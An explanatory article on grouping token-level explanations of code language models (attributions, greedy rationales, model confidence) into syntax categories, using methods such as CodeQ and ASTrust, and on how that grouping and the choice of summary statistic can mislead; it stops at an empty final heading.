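# Grouping token-level explanations of language models into syntax categories, and what the grouping can hide

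## What are token-level and category-level explanations?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It processes the text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, symbols or pieces of white space. A token-level explanation gives each token a score, which might measure how much a word in a question influenced the first word of the model's answer. A category-level explanation sorts the tokens into classes that people defined beforehand, such as loops, operators, nouns or punctuation, and reports one score per class. Much of the work on category-level explanations deals with models that write computer programs, where the grammar of the programming language provides a ready set of classes.

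### A short program in tokens

Hugging Face's *Training a new tokenizer from an old one*, a page in an online course by a company that distributes language models, works through a Python function of three lines. The first line gives the function its name and its two inputs:

```
def add_numbers(a, b):
```

The second line, in triple quotes, is a docstring, a description for human readers:

```
    """Add the two numbers `a` and `b`."""
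```

The third line makes the function hand back the sum of its inputs:

```
    return a + b
```

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cuts these three lines into 36 tokens. Below, bars separate the tokens, a dot stands for a space, and an arrow stands for a line break.

```
def | ·add | _ | n | umbers | ( | a | , | ·b | ): | ↵
· | · | · | ·""" | Add | ·the | ·two | ·numbers | ·` | a | ` | ·and | ·` | b | ` | ." | "" | ↵
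· | · | · | ·return | ·a | ·+ | ·b
```

The tokenizer splits the function's name into four tokens and cuts the word "numbers" between "n" and "umbers". Eight tokens contain only white space. One token combines a closing parenthesis and a colon, which are separate symbols in Python's grammar.

These cuts come from statistics. A tokenizer starts from characters or bytes and learns to merge them into longer fragments according to how often they occur together in a large body of text (Li, Deng and Nie, *TokDrift*, 2025), so different training text gives different tokens. When Hugging Face trained a new tokenizer on Python code, it split the same function into 27 tokens, with each indentation as a single token and "numbers" kept whole. Researchers also try other ways to bring tokens closer to grammar. *LangMAP* (2026) adapts tokenization to the language at hand, which lowered the share of programmer-chosen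 names split into several tokens by 0.009 on average across eight tokenizers and nine programming languages.

A compiler or interpreter, by contrast, splits a program by fixed rules. It always reads `x+1` as a name, an operator and a number, with or without spaces between them. Li and colleagues used this difference to rewrite programs so that the model's tokens changed while the meaning stayed the same. For example, putting a space after the dot in `.factorial` turns the tokens ".factor" and "ial" into "." and " factorial". The strongest of their nine models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, changed its prediction in 6.09% of the cases where the tokens changed, and in up to 60% under a single rewrite rule. So the way a name is split can affect the model's output, and an analysis that joins the fragments back into whole names discards that information.

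### Attributions, rationales and model confidence

Suppose a model has received the first 35 tokens of the function and now predicts the last one, the "b" after the plus sign. Researchers can assign several kinds of scores to tokens.

An attribution gives each of the 35 input tokens a number that measures how much the token influenced the prediction. The number can be signed, positive if the token made "b" more probable and negative if it made "b" less probable. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, run the model on many altered copies of the input and estimate each token's contribution from the changes in the output. This takes a lot of computation. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) estimate that one explanation with a common variant of SHAP takes about 2*p* + 2,048 runs of the model for an input of *p* tokens,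 or 3,048 runs for 500 tokens.

A rationale is a small set of input tokens that suffices, on its own, for the model to make the same prediction. In its plain form it has no weights: a token belongs to the set or does not. Finding the smallest such set is intractable, so Khati and colleagues, whose method CodeQ groups rationales into syntax categories, adopt a greedy procedure from earlier work by Vafa and colleagues. The procedure starts from an empty context and tries every input token by itself. It keeps the token that gives the predicted token the highest probability, then tries each remaining token together with the one it kept, and continues until the kept tokens suffice. If *r* is the set so far and *w* the predicted token, each step adds the token *j* that maximises

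P(*w* | *r* ∪ {*j*}).

For a predicted `else` in one Python example, the rationale included "if", "self", "context", an equals sign and a line break.

Two features of rationales matter for any later grouping. First, they strictly speaking describe a retrained model. A model trained only on unbroken text can give unstable predictions from a few scattered tokens, so Khati and colleagues first train it further on inputs with randomly masked tokens. Second, a sufficient set of tokens may not be the only one. In the example function, the name "b" occurs in both the parameter list and the docstring. If either occurrence is enough, the greedy procedure will keep one and leave out the other, even if both influenced the original prediction.

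Model confidence is a different sort of quantity, because it belongs to the token that the model outputs. The model computes a raw score *y* for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token *i*) = exp(*y*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ).

*Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations* (Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASTrust, a method that groups these probabilities by syntax. In one parameter list from the paper, the comma has a probability of 0.5 and the opening parenthesis has a probability of 0.07.

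Attributions and rationales both concern what influenced an output, whereas model confidence measures how probable the output was. If the model gives the final "b" a probability of 0.95, it may have relied on the parameter list, the docstring, or just programmers' habit of writing "b" after "a". Palacio and colleagues propose confidence as a proxy for the model's reasoning process, but they explicitly assume only that a token's probability is a reasonable guide to whether the token is correct. Researchers call a model with this property well calibrated. Under that assumption, low confidence can direct a programmer to the parts of a program that need checking, but it does not show which input tokens produced the error.

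### Syntax trees and parts of speech

To sort the tokens of a program into categories, most methods need to know what role each piece of the text has. An abstract syntax tree (AST) records this. A parser builds the tree from the program's text according to the grammar of the language, with larger constructions at the top and their components below. With the node types in the documentation of Python's *ast* module, put into ordinary words, the tree of the example function looks like this:

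```
function definition, with the name add_numbers
    parameters
        a
        b
    body
        docstring
        return statement
            binary operation
                left side: the name a
                operator: addition
                right side: the name b
```

The last "b" of the function is thus a name, but it is also part of a binary operation, a return statement and a function definition. All of these descriptions are correct, but a method that assigns one category per token can use only one of them.

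The tree above contains no parentheses, commas or colons because an abstract syntax tree leaves out details that its structure already implies. Tree-sitter's *Basic Parsing* describes the concrete syntax tree, which has a node for every grammar token, including punctuation. CodeQ and ASTrust both use Tree-sitter, a parsing tool for many programming languages, so punctuation can appear as a category in an analysis that its authors describe as AST-based.

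Programs also contain ordinary language in docstrings, comments and names. This text is usually categorized by part of speech, which groups words by their grammatical role in a sentence. Khati and colleagues use eleven categories: nouns, verbs, adjectives, pronouns, adverbs, determiners, prepositions, cardinal numbers, modals (such as "must"), conjunctions and particles. In the example docstring, "Add" is a verb, "the" a determiner, "two" a cardinal number, "numbers" a noun and "and" a conjunction. The variable `a` names a number in this function, but a program that tags English text could easily mistake it for the indefinite article and label it a determiner.

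### Why people want categories

The most immediate reason to group tokens is that token-level explanations are long. If every token gets a score against each token before it, an explanation of the whole three-line example function has 630 numbers, and an explanation of 500 tokens has 124,750. Khati and colleagues argue that this much detail leads to cognitive overload, and that developers think about programs in more abstract units anyway.

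The problem is worse when a token is only a fragment of a name. Khati and colleagues give the example of `readFile()`, which a tokenizer splits into "read", "File" and further pieces. A score for one of these pieces means little to a reader, as does a score for "umbers" in the function above. A category such as "identifier", the technical term for a name in a program, groups the pieces of a name together.

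The remaining reason to use categories is that a developer cannot tell from a single prediction whether a pattern is typical of the model. Khati and colleagues mention the claim that a model "consistently understands conditional logic", which no one can refute with explanations of isolated outputs. Individual tokens are also hard to compare between programs, because one program may have a variable called "timeout" and another may not. Nearly all programs have names, operators and punctuation, so grouping tokens into such categories makes it possible to combine thousands of cases. In CodeQ's study of code completion, the team sampled 30 sets of rationales for each of 400 prompts, or 12,000 sequences in total.

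This last reason involves the distinction between local and global explanations. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the final "b" of the example. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a dataset. This distinction is separate from the one between tokens and categories, although the literature often treats the two together. For instance, ASTrust can annotate the syntax tree of a single snippet with confidence values, which is a local explanation at the level of syntactic units. A count of how often the equals sign appears in rationales across 12,000 sequences would be global but still at the level of tokens. When a paper reports that categories gave a clearer picture than tokens, the gain could have come from the categories or from the larger number of examples.

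### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process the model used to reach its prediction.

They illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights supposedly important tokens. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words convincing and the highlighted punctuation suspicious, so they accept right answers more often and perform better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with what the model did. The example is especially relevant to syntax categories because its users respond only to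 the category of the highlighted tokens.

Neither approval from users nor agreement with human choices can therefore establish faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) reports that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with passages that people marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should be kept out of the assessment of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

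Only indirect tests remain. A common one deletes the highest-scoring tokens and checks whether the prediction changes. Such tests also rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that token-score explanations assume that parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since tests with different assumptions can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the process it describes, so requiring perfect faithfulness would rule out all of them.

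A category-level explanation simplifies twice, first by reducing the model's behavior to token scores and then by grouping those scores, and each step raises a separate question. The first is whether the token scores are faithful to the model. Khati and colleagues call greedy rationales faithful by design because the selected tokens preserve the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test any claim of built-in interpretability, and by that standard this claim still needs evidence. Showing that a few tokens are sufficient on their own does not prove that the model relied on them when it had the whole text. Model confidence raises a different problem. The probabilities come directly from the model and are accurate as probabilities, but they are misleading when read as a measure of influence.

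The other question is whether the category scores are faithful to the token scores. Imagine that an attribution method gives nearly all the influence on the final "b" to one token, the "b" in the parameter list, and almost none to the four fragments of `add_numbers`. An analyst could correctly calculate a high score for identifiers, but a reader may then conclude that the function's name helped the model, which the token scores contradict. Category scores can also accurately summarise token scores that have little to do with the model. Deleting high-scoring tokens and rerunning the model would expose the poor attributions, but to find a misleading summary, the analyst has to compare the category scores with the token scores.

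## How does a method get from tokens to syntax categories?

CodeQ and ASTrust, which come from the same research group at William & Mary, both produce scores for syntax categories. CodeQ derives these scores from rationales, while ASTrust derives them from the probabilities of the output tokens. Both rely on a syntax tree for the category labels, and in both methods some tokens do not fit the tree.

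### The greedy search for a rationale

CodeQ takes its first step from Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. They define the best rationale for a predicted token *w* as the smallest set *r* of earlier tokens from which the model would still predict *w*:

minimise |*r*| subject to argmaxᵥ P(*v* | *r*) = *w*.

Here |*r*| is the number of tokens in the set, and argmaxᵥ is the token *v* with the highest probability in the vocabulary. The condition therefore requires *w* to be the model's top prediction, however low its probability. In one of the paper's examples, a news sentence says that the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty. GPT-2 could predict "constitutionality" from only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", and the rationale left out "on Tuesday".

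Finding the smallest set for certain would mean checking every possible set. The final "b" of the function `add_numbers` has 35 tokens before it, which can form about 34 billion sets. The greedy search instead builds one set, adding at each step the token that gives *w* the highest probability, until *w* is the top prediction.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate one round with the target word "bark" and a rationale that so far contains only "dogs". The probability of "bark" is 0.03 after adding "and", 0.04 after "The", 0.13 after "hungry" and 0.41 after "loud". The search adds "loud" and checks whether "bark" is now the top prediction. If not, it repeats the round with the remaining words.

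This search takes much less computation than an exhaustive one. A three-token rationale for the final "b" takes 35 + 34 + 33 = 102 runs of the model, most of them on very short inputs. The search uses only the model's output probabilities.

A greedy search may not find the smallest sufficient set of tokens. It evaluates each token by what it adds to those already chosen, so it can miss two tokens that are useless separately but sufficient together. Tiny differences in probability can also determine which of two nearly equivalent tokens it picks, such as the two earlier occurrences of "b". That choice matters more once the tokens have category labels, because the "b" in the parameter list counts toward identifiers, while the one in the docstring may count toward natural language.

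Vafa and colleagues point out that the search always ends, because in the worst case the rationale grows to the full context. This assumes that *w* is the model's top prediction from the full context. Programs that generate text often draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so *w* may be only the second or tenth most probable token. In that case, even the full context fails the stopping condition.

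### Fine-tuning for partial input

Vafa and colleagues use GPT-2 to show why the search needs a model that can handle scattered tokens. When the only visible word is "the", and it is not in the first position, GPT-2's top prediction for the next word is another "the". A search using such probabilities would pick tokens that have little to do with the original prediction.

To address this, they train the models further on randomly masked text, a method they call word dropout, which CodeQ adopted. They mix it with ordinary training on complete text and report that the models predict from complete text as well as they did before fine-tuning.

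Another test of the idea used an artificial language where the right answer is known. Each string has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and a last digit that repeats whichever digit was in the majority. When a model is given only a few of the 17 digits, its prediction of the last digit should be uncertain. The predictions of the model trained with word dropout were appropriately uncertain, while those of the model trained only on complete strings did not reflect the uncertainty. Yet the two models predicted equally well from complete strings.

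Good predictions on complete text before and after fine-tuning do not show that the model uses the same tokens both times. Word dropout may change which tokens it uses, because it trains the model to predict from whatever cues are left. Using the rationales to explain the original model therefore requires a separate comparison of the tokens that the two versions use.

The first version of the CodeQ paper, *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025), describes this step for codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter model trained on Python. The team trained it for another 60,000 steps on its original training data, with a word dropout rate of 0.5. The fine-tuned model then both wrote the code and supplied the rationales. This makes the analysis consistent, but it applies to the modified codeparrot-small rather than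 the version people can download.

Vafa and colleagues noticed that if every subset of the context is equally likely, nearly all training examples contain about half the words, so they changed the sampling to produce subsets of many different sizes. A dropout rate of 0.5 applied independently to each token would bring the problem back. In a context of 100 tokens, it would almost always leave between 35 and 65 visible, whereas the greedy search starts with one.

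### From a token matrix to a category matrix

After the search, CodeQ arranges the rationales in a matrix. Each row is a predicted token, each column is a possible source token, and each cell shows whether, or how strongly, the source token belongs to the prediction's rationale. CodeQ then maps the tokens in both the rows and the columns to their categories.

The last line of `add_numbers` can serve as an illustration. The rationales below are invented and shorter than real ones might be.

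| Predicted token | Rationale |
|---|---|
| `return` | `def` and `):` |
| `a` | `return` and the `a` in the parameter list |
| `+` | `return` and the `a` just before it |
| `b` | `+` and the `b` in the parameter list |

With four categories, the eight entries become these counts:

| Category of predicted token | Keyword | Identifier | Operator | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
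| Identifier | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 2 in the middle row means that the model twice predicted an identifier with the help of an identifier. In the invented example, it predicted "a" from "a" and "b" from "b". The count would be the same if the model had predicted "b" from the name of the function. The mapping also discards the order of the tokens, as Palacio and colleagues acknowledge when they describe it.

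The contents of the cells are less clear. In the 2026 version of the CodeQ paper, Khati and colleagues call the token matrix binary, so a cell should contain 1 if the source token is in the rationale and 0 if it is not. But they report "rationale probabilities", with a median below 0.012 for individual tokens. The median of zeros and ones can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so either they averaged some values before taking the median, or the cells contained probabilities.

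The 2025 version supports the second reading, since it describes each cell as an estimated probability for a pair of source and target tokens. This is probably the probability of the target when the source token joined the rationale. In the barking dogs example, "loud" would then receive 0.41, although "dogs" was already in the rationale and contributed to the figure. Tokens that join later would often score higher simply because more of the context is visible by then.

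The meaning of an average of 0.07 depends on what the cells contain. If they are binary, 7 per cent of the possible sources were in the rationale. If they are probabilities of the predicted token, 0.07 is how probable that token had become on average, not a share of influence.

### Thirty trials and many snippets

Each matrix describes one snippet. To describe a model's general behaviour, CodeQ combines matrices from many snippets in a reduction step. The formula lets the analyst choose the summary statistic, such as an average, a median or a maximum.

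For the code-completion study, the team prepared four sets of 100 prompts. The first set contains beginnings of Python functions, each cut off at a random point after the first line. The second set adds an English description to each beginning. The third contains the description and only the function's signature (its name and list of inputs). The fourth contains only the description. After the model completes the code, the team joins the prompt and the completion and analyses them as one text, so a rationale can contain tokens that the model itself wrote.

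They repeated the procedure 30 times for every prompt. The greedy search has no random component, so it should return the same rationale each time for a fixed model and text. The trials can therefore differ only if the model wrote different completions, which suggests that the completions were sampled at random. The stopping condition may fail when completions are sampled this way.

Each trial gives one combined matrix per set of 100 prompts. For their heatmaps, the researchers took the median over the 30 trials. When a pair of categories first appeared in a later trial, they added it to the result. They also used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws from the values already observed, to ensure at least 100 values per category. Bootstrapping helps estimate how uncertain a summary is, but it cannot make up for missing observations. If a rare category has five values, a bootstrapped list of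 100 contains only those five, repeated. Similarly, 3,000 completions from 100 prompts cover no more programming situations than the prompts do.

### How ASTrust passes confidence up a tree

In ASTrust, Palacio and colleagues record the probability the model gives each token of the code, and attach these probabilities to a syntax tree. This requires no search or fine-tuning.

The first operation, called alignment, connects each token to a leaf of the syntax tree, a node with nothing below it. For example, the tokens "flo" and "at" both belong to the leaf `float`. The second operation, clustering, passes the values up from the leaves to the larger constructions that contain them.

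Their worked example is the parameter list `(string, character)`. The tokenizer splits both names in two, and the two halves of each name happen to have the same probability. The five leaves have these values:

| Leaf | `(` | `string` | `,` | `character` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The parent node, which represents the whole parameter list, receives 0.23, the mean of the five leaves. The formal definition in the same paper specifies the median, which would be 0.1.

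A local explanation needs only the tree with a number at every node. For a global explanation, ASTrust sorts the node types into ten categories: decisions, data structures, exceptions, iterations, functional programming, operators, testing, scope, data types and natural language. Palacio and colleagues chose these categories by hand from Tree-sitter's node types for Python, with common programming terms in mind. A category's final score is its mean over the dataset, estimated by bootstrapping. A category that does not occur in a snippet gets an empty value there, so its absence does not count as zero confidence.

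The same token's probability can enter this average more than once. The keyword `if` is a leaf and the complete `if` statement is a node above it. ASTrust puts both into the category of decisions, so the keyword's probability counts by itself and again as part of the statement. An `if` statement also contains the code that runs when the condition holds. If that code contains a long error message, the model's confidence in the wording of the message can affect its score for decisions.

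ASTrust gives a number for each category of output, such as 0.74 for iterations in one of the models, while CodeQ gives a number for each pair of output and input categories. ASTrust's results therefore cannot show whether a model predicted loops from other loops or from the comments above them.

### Tokens that cross grammatical boundaries

Alignment is simple when every token lies inside one leaf, but real tokenizers produce some tokens that span more than one. GPT-2's token `):` in `add_numbers` covers two leaves, and the token ".factor" in the study by Li and colleagues combines a dot with part of a name. Such tokens contradict what Palacio and colleagues say of ASTrust, that several tokens may correspond to one leaf but one token never corresponds to several leaves.

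A method can assign the token `.factor` to punctuation because it starts with a dot, or to identifiers because most of its characters belong to a name. It can also split the score between the two categories, but then someone has to choose the proportions. None of these rules follows from the model, which produced a single probability for the whole token. The choice doesn't affect `):` if all punctuation is in one category, but the method needs a rule if brackets are in a different category from the colons that open a block of code.

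These junctions are common. Li and colleagues searched GitHub and found 107 million matches in Python for a dot directly followed by a name. Tokenizers split text differently, so not every junction produces a mixed token. Where one does, the program's layout can change the category scores. For example, adding a space after the dot in `.factorial` replaces a mixed token and a fragment with one punctuation token and one whole identifier.

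Fragments of names cause a milder version of the problem. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a model family from Meta, cuts `sortedLst` into three pieces but `sorted_lst` into only two. A method that counts tokens would therefore count the same variable as three identifiers in one naming style and two in the other. Joining the pieces before counting avoids this. Li and colleagues found some support for joining them when they compared the internal states of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct before and after a change of spelling or spacing. In the first layer, the states had almost nothing in common. In the middle layers, they became similar for most of the changes, as one would expect if the model represented both versions as the same name or expression.

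Their behavioural results, by contrast, suggest that fragments matter. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, changing the naming style switched the outcome between correct and incorrect in 10.82% of cases when the fragments of at least one name changed, and in 6.61% when none did. Longer programs are more likely to contain a name whose fragments change and may be more fragile for other reasons, so the gap does not isolate the effect of fragments. Still, the gap is a reason to keep the fragments' scores available after joining them.

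Differences in vocabulary also complicate comparisons between models. Li and colleagues report that even models from one family, such as Llama 3 and Llama 4, often share less than half of their vocabulary. The same program may therefore yield different token counts per category for two models, even before they make any predictions.

### One token inside several constructions

A token that fits neatly into one leaf still belongs to every construction above that leaf. The following loop counts down to zero:

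```
while n > 0:
    n = n - 1
```

This is a sequence of ten tokens in Python's grammar. The first `n` is an identifier, part of a comparison, and part of a loop. An analyst who wants to know how much the loop matters could use any of three rules. The first rule categorizes each token only by its leaf in the syntax tree, so the loop category contains just the keyword `while`. The second assigns each token to the smallest construction around it, and the third assigns it to every construction that contains it.

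| Rule | Tokens in the loop category | Tokens in other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf only | 1 | identifiers 3, operators 3, numbers 2, punctuation 1 |
| Smallest construction | 2 | comparison 3, assignment 2, arithmetic 3 |
| All constructions | 10 | comparison 3, assignment 5, arithmetic 3 |

Depending on the rule, the loop category contains one, two or ten of the ten tokens. Under the third rule, a token can count in more than one category. The memberships add up to 21, so the category scores no longer divide up a fixed total. Any of the rules can be reasonable. The first suits a question about keywords, and the third suits one about whole blocks of code. But a chart that uses the label "loops" without stating the rule can mislead, because readers will probably think it means the whole block.

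ASTrust's tree follows the third rule, since every node collects the values below it. CodeQ's description first assigns each token to a leaf, then refers to several levels of concepts between the leaf and the root. Its list of categories also mixes levels, with punctuation and operators next to expressions and statements. An operator is normally part of an expression, and an expression is often part of a statement, so a token's label depends on which level takes precedence.

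In their CodeQ results, Palacio and colleagues found that for prompts with truncated functions, loops influenced the prediction of loops, and exceptions influenced the prediction of exceptions. They attribute these self-dependencies to the mapping, which can put a source token and the token it helps to predict into the same category. In a Python `for` loop, for example, `in` has to follow the loop variable. If the mapping puts both `for` and `in` under loops, a model that has learned this rule will appear to predict loops from loops.

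The tree can also change after a token is predicted. When a model has written `return a`, `a` is the entire return value. After the model adds `+ b`, `a` becomes the left side of an addition. CodeQ parses the text after the completion is finished, so it may label a token with a structure that didn't exist when the model wrote it. The finished tree usually describes the program better, but it sometimes misdescribes the code as it stood when the model predicted a token.

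### Identifiers that are also nouns

Programmers choose meaningful names, and a name such as `character` or `angle` is both an identifier and an English noun. CodeQ's inventory has categories for identifiers and for nouns.

Khati and colleagues count about 69,300 identifiers and about 68,200 nouns. These totals are so close that the same tokens may appear in both. Similar totals would result if identifiers received a part of speech as well as a grammatical category and most names were nouns.

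But similar totals don't establish that the noun and identifier labels cover the same tokens. English nouns also come from docstrings, comments and the descriptions in the prompts, while many identifiers, such as `i` or `self`, are not nouns. The two sets could be almost the same size by coincidence. Checking this would require counting the tokens that have both labels, only the identifier label, and only the noun label.

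The answer affects any comparison between code and natural language. Suppose a model relies on the variable name `angle`. With double labels, this one token raises the scores for both identifiers and nouns, and a reader may conclude that the model used both the program and English text around it. ASTrust avoids the double count crudely, by putting identifiers in the natural-language category with comments and strings. A variable name therefore counts as natural language in ASTrust but can count as part of the program in CodeQ, which makes scores with similar labels hard to compare across the two methods.

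An example from the 2025 CodeQ paper shows why it helps to separate natural language from code. The model had predicted `else`, and the rationale contained the word "if" twice. Both words came from the English part of the prompt, not from a conditional in the code. Someone who saw only the tokens could easily assume that the model was continuing an `if` statement, which would make the explanation look better than it was. CodeQ handles this with an extra level above the categories, which records whether a source token belongs to natural language or to programming language.

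### Code that a parser cannot analyse

Language models often work with text that breaks the programming language's grammar, because a function is unfinished, a bracket is missing or the prompt is partly in English. Tree-sitter still returns a tree for such text and marks the parts it cannot fit into the grammar as errors. CodeQ then treats "errors" as a category.

In the table of Khati and colleagues, the largest programming-language category consists of tokens to which the analysis assigns no syntactic role. It contains about 180,000 tokens, or roughly 34 per cent of the programming-language counts. The exact share is uncertain because the counts in the paper's discussion differ from those in the table.

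Some of the errors in the syntax tree may come from the prompts. Three of the four sets of prompts contain a request in English, and the team parsed the whole text, including the request, as Python. Palacio and colleagues say that such descriptions show up as errors in the tree. Other errors could come from unfinished completions or from real mistakes by the model, which was weak. It solved 3.8 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a common programming test, with a single attempt at each.

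Knowing which kinds of tokens make up the error category would change how to interpret it. The 2025 paper counts errors among the "meaningless" rationales, together with indentation and punctuation, and treats the frequency of these rationales as a sign that the model relies on irrelevant input. If many of the error tokens are words from the user's request, they are relevant, because a model that writes a function from an English description should use that description.

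As a check, the team separated the descriptions from the code and labelled them as natural language. They found a similar number of categories and no effect on the overall distribution of rationales. This is somewhat reassuring about the overall results, but it leaves the source of the errors unclear. If the descriptions accounted for most of them, relabelling should have made the error category shrink noticeably. Either most errors have some other origin, or the comparison was too coarse to detect the change. Breaking down the 180,000 tokens into English text, unfinished code and faulty code would show where the errors come from.

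The same difficulty arises in ASTrust's user study, where the prompts included code with missing colons, missing parentheses and wrong indentation. Programmers most need an explanation when code has errors like these, which is also when the syntax tree is least reliable. A missing parenthesis can change how the parser reads the tokens after it, so a low score may be assigned to a construction that the programmer never intended to write.

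### Grouping by location instead of syntax

Categories do not have to come from grammatical roles. For a second task, writing tests for Java programs, CodeQ groups tokens by their place in the file. The inventory follows earlier work called eWASH, which selects parts of a source file to fit into a model's limited input. A small class for a bank account shows the idea:

```
class Account {
    int balance;
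    Account(int start) { balance = start; }
    void deposit(int amount) { balance = balance + amount; }
}
```

Suppose the model has to write a test for `deposit`, which makes `deposit` the focal method, the one under test. The line `int balance;` declares a field, a piece of data that every account has, and the next line is the constructor, which sets up a new account. The inventory by location has categories for these parts and for method signatures. The name `balance` occurs four times in the class. A syntactic inventory would count four identifiers, whereas the inventory by location counts one occurrence in a field, one in the constructor and two in the focal method.

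Grouping tokens by part of the file reduces several of the earlier difficulties. A token that combines a bracket and a semicolon usually lies within one part, so it needs no special rule, and it doesn't matter whether `balance` is an identifier or a noun. Parts can still overlap. A signature is part of a method, so the inventory needs a rule for whether the first half of `deposit` counts as signature or as focal method. Grouping also still requires a parser, or some other tool, to find where each part begins and ends.

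The scores show which part of the file the model drew on. If a test for `deposit` creates an account with a starting balance, a developer can use them to check whether the constructor contributed to that line. To see whether the model used the constructor's name, its parameter or the assignment inside it, the developer still needs the syntax categories or the tokens themselves.

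## What happens to the scores when the tokens of a category are combined?

Most categories contain more than one token, so an analyst needs a rule for combining their scores into one. Different rules can make different categories look most important, even when the token scores and category labels stay the same.

### Common summaries

Take a category of *n* tokens with the scores *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Analysts usually summarise it in one of these ways:

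| Summary | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count | *n* | How many tokens of this category does the explanation contain? |
| Sum | Σ *a*ᵢ | How much did these tokens raise or lower the prediction in total? |
| Signed mean | (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ | How much did one token raise or lower it on average? |
| Mean of absolute values | (1/*n*) Σ \|*a*ᵢ\| | How large was the average effect, in either direction? |
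| Median | middle value of the sorted scores | What was the effect of a typical token? |
| Maximum | max *a*ᵢ | How large was the effect of the most supportive token? |

In an invented example, an attribution method scores 13 tokens for one prediction. Ten punctuation tokens get +0.03 each, one conditional keyword gets +0.20, and two operators get +0.40 and −0.38.

| Summary | Punctuation | Conditional | Operators | Ranked first |
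|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 10 | 1 | 2 | punctuation |
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | punctuation |
| Signed mean | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 | conditional |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.39 | operators |
| Median | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 | conditional |
| Maximum | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.40 | operators |

Each category ranks first under two of the six summaries. All the calculations are correct, so a chart of category scores means little unless it shows which summary was used.

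For some attribution methods, the sum of a category's token scores can be read as that category's part of the model's output. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) explains that the LIME or SHAP scores of all the tokens add up to approximately that output. A category's sum can still differ from the effect of removing the whole category at once, because tokens can have joint effects.

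In a plain rationale, every token scores 1 or 0, so the sum is the number of the category's tokens that the search selected, and both means are the share it selected. The median is 0 unless the search selected at least half of the category's tokens, and the maximum is 1 if it selected any of them.

### Large categories and base rates

When categories are ranked by a count or a sum, one can come first simply because it has many tokens. Khati and colleagues found an extreme case when they applied CodeQ to test generation in Java. The fields of a class had an average probability of 0.006, compared with 0.5 for the method under test, yet they contributed the most tokens, about 11,000.

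Noise makes this worse. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that a word like "the" can get a high total from many small, noisy scores across a dataset, even if it is irrelevant to the model. The same could happen with commas and brackets in code.

A base-rate correction compares how often a category appears in rationales with how often it was available:

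ratio = (category's share of rationale tokens) / (category's share of context tokens).

A ratio of 1 is what random selection would give on average. In the following invented example, the context has 1,000 tokens and the rationales have 200:

| Category | Context tokens | Rationale tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 500 (50%) | 80 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Identifiers | 300 (30%) | 70 (35%) | 1.17 |
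| Operators | 150 (15%) | 30 (15%) | 1.00 |
| Conditionals | 50 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 2.00 |

Punctuation is the most frequent category in the rationales, even though the search selected it less often than expected by chance. The search selected conditionals, the least frequent category, twice as often as expected by chance. CodeQ ranks categories by raw counts, which don't correct for how often each would be selected by chance.

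A rationale can only include tokens that come before the predicted one, so early tokens have more chances to be included than late ones. In the function `add_numbers`, the keyword `def` was available for all 35 later predictions and the plus sign for only one. Each is 1 of 36 tokens (2.8 per cent), but `def` accounts for 5.6 per cent of the 630 pairs of a predicted token and an earlier token, and the plus sign for 0.2 per cent. If an analyst compares the context shares with shares of tokens instead of shares of pairs, categories that tend to occur late in a function will look under-used.

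The ratio is also unstable for rare categories. If a category makes up 0.5 per cent of the context, choosing the 200 rationale tokens at random would include one of its tokens on average, so a second one raises the ratio from 1 to 2.

Mor and colleagues correct for frequency by subtraction instead. They work with anchors, which are words that usually preserve the model's prediction as long as they stay in place while other words change at random. A word's score is

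(1/α) × (its share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (its share of all non-anchors),

where α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. With their setting of α = 0.5, this is twice the first share minus the second. In a set of tweets about the coronavirus, the correction moved "corona" from the 20 highest-ranked words for positive tweets to about position 750.

For the example above, with rationale tokens in place of anchors, the formula gives 0.41 for identifiers, 0.28 for punctuation, 0.16 for conditionals and 0.15 for operators. Punctuation falls only to second place, whereas the ratio puts it last. The ratio measures how readily the search selects a token once it is available, while the result of the subtraction still depends partly on the category's size. An analyst who reports a corrected ranking therefore also has to state which correction was used.

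### Positive and negative scores

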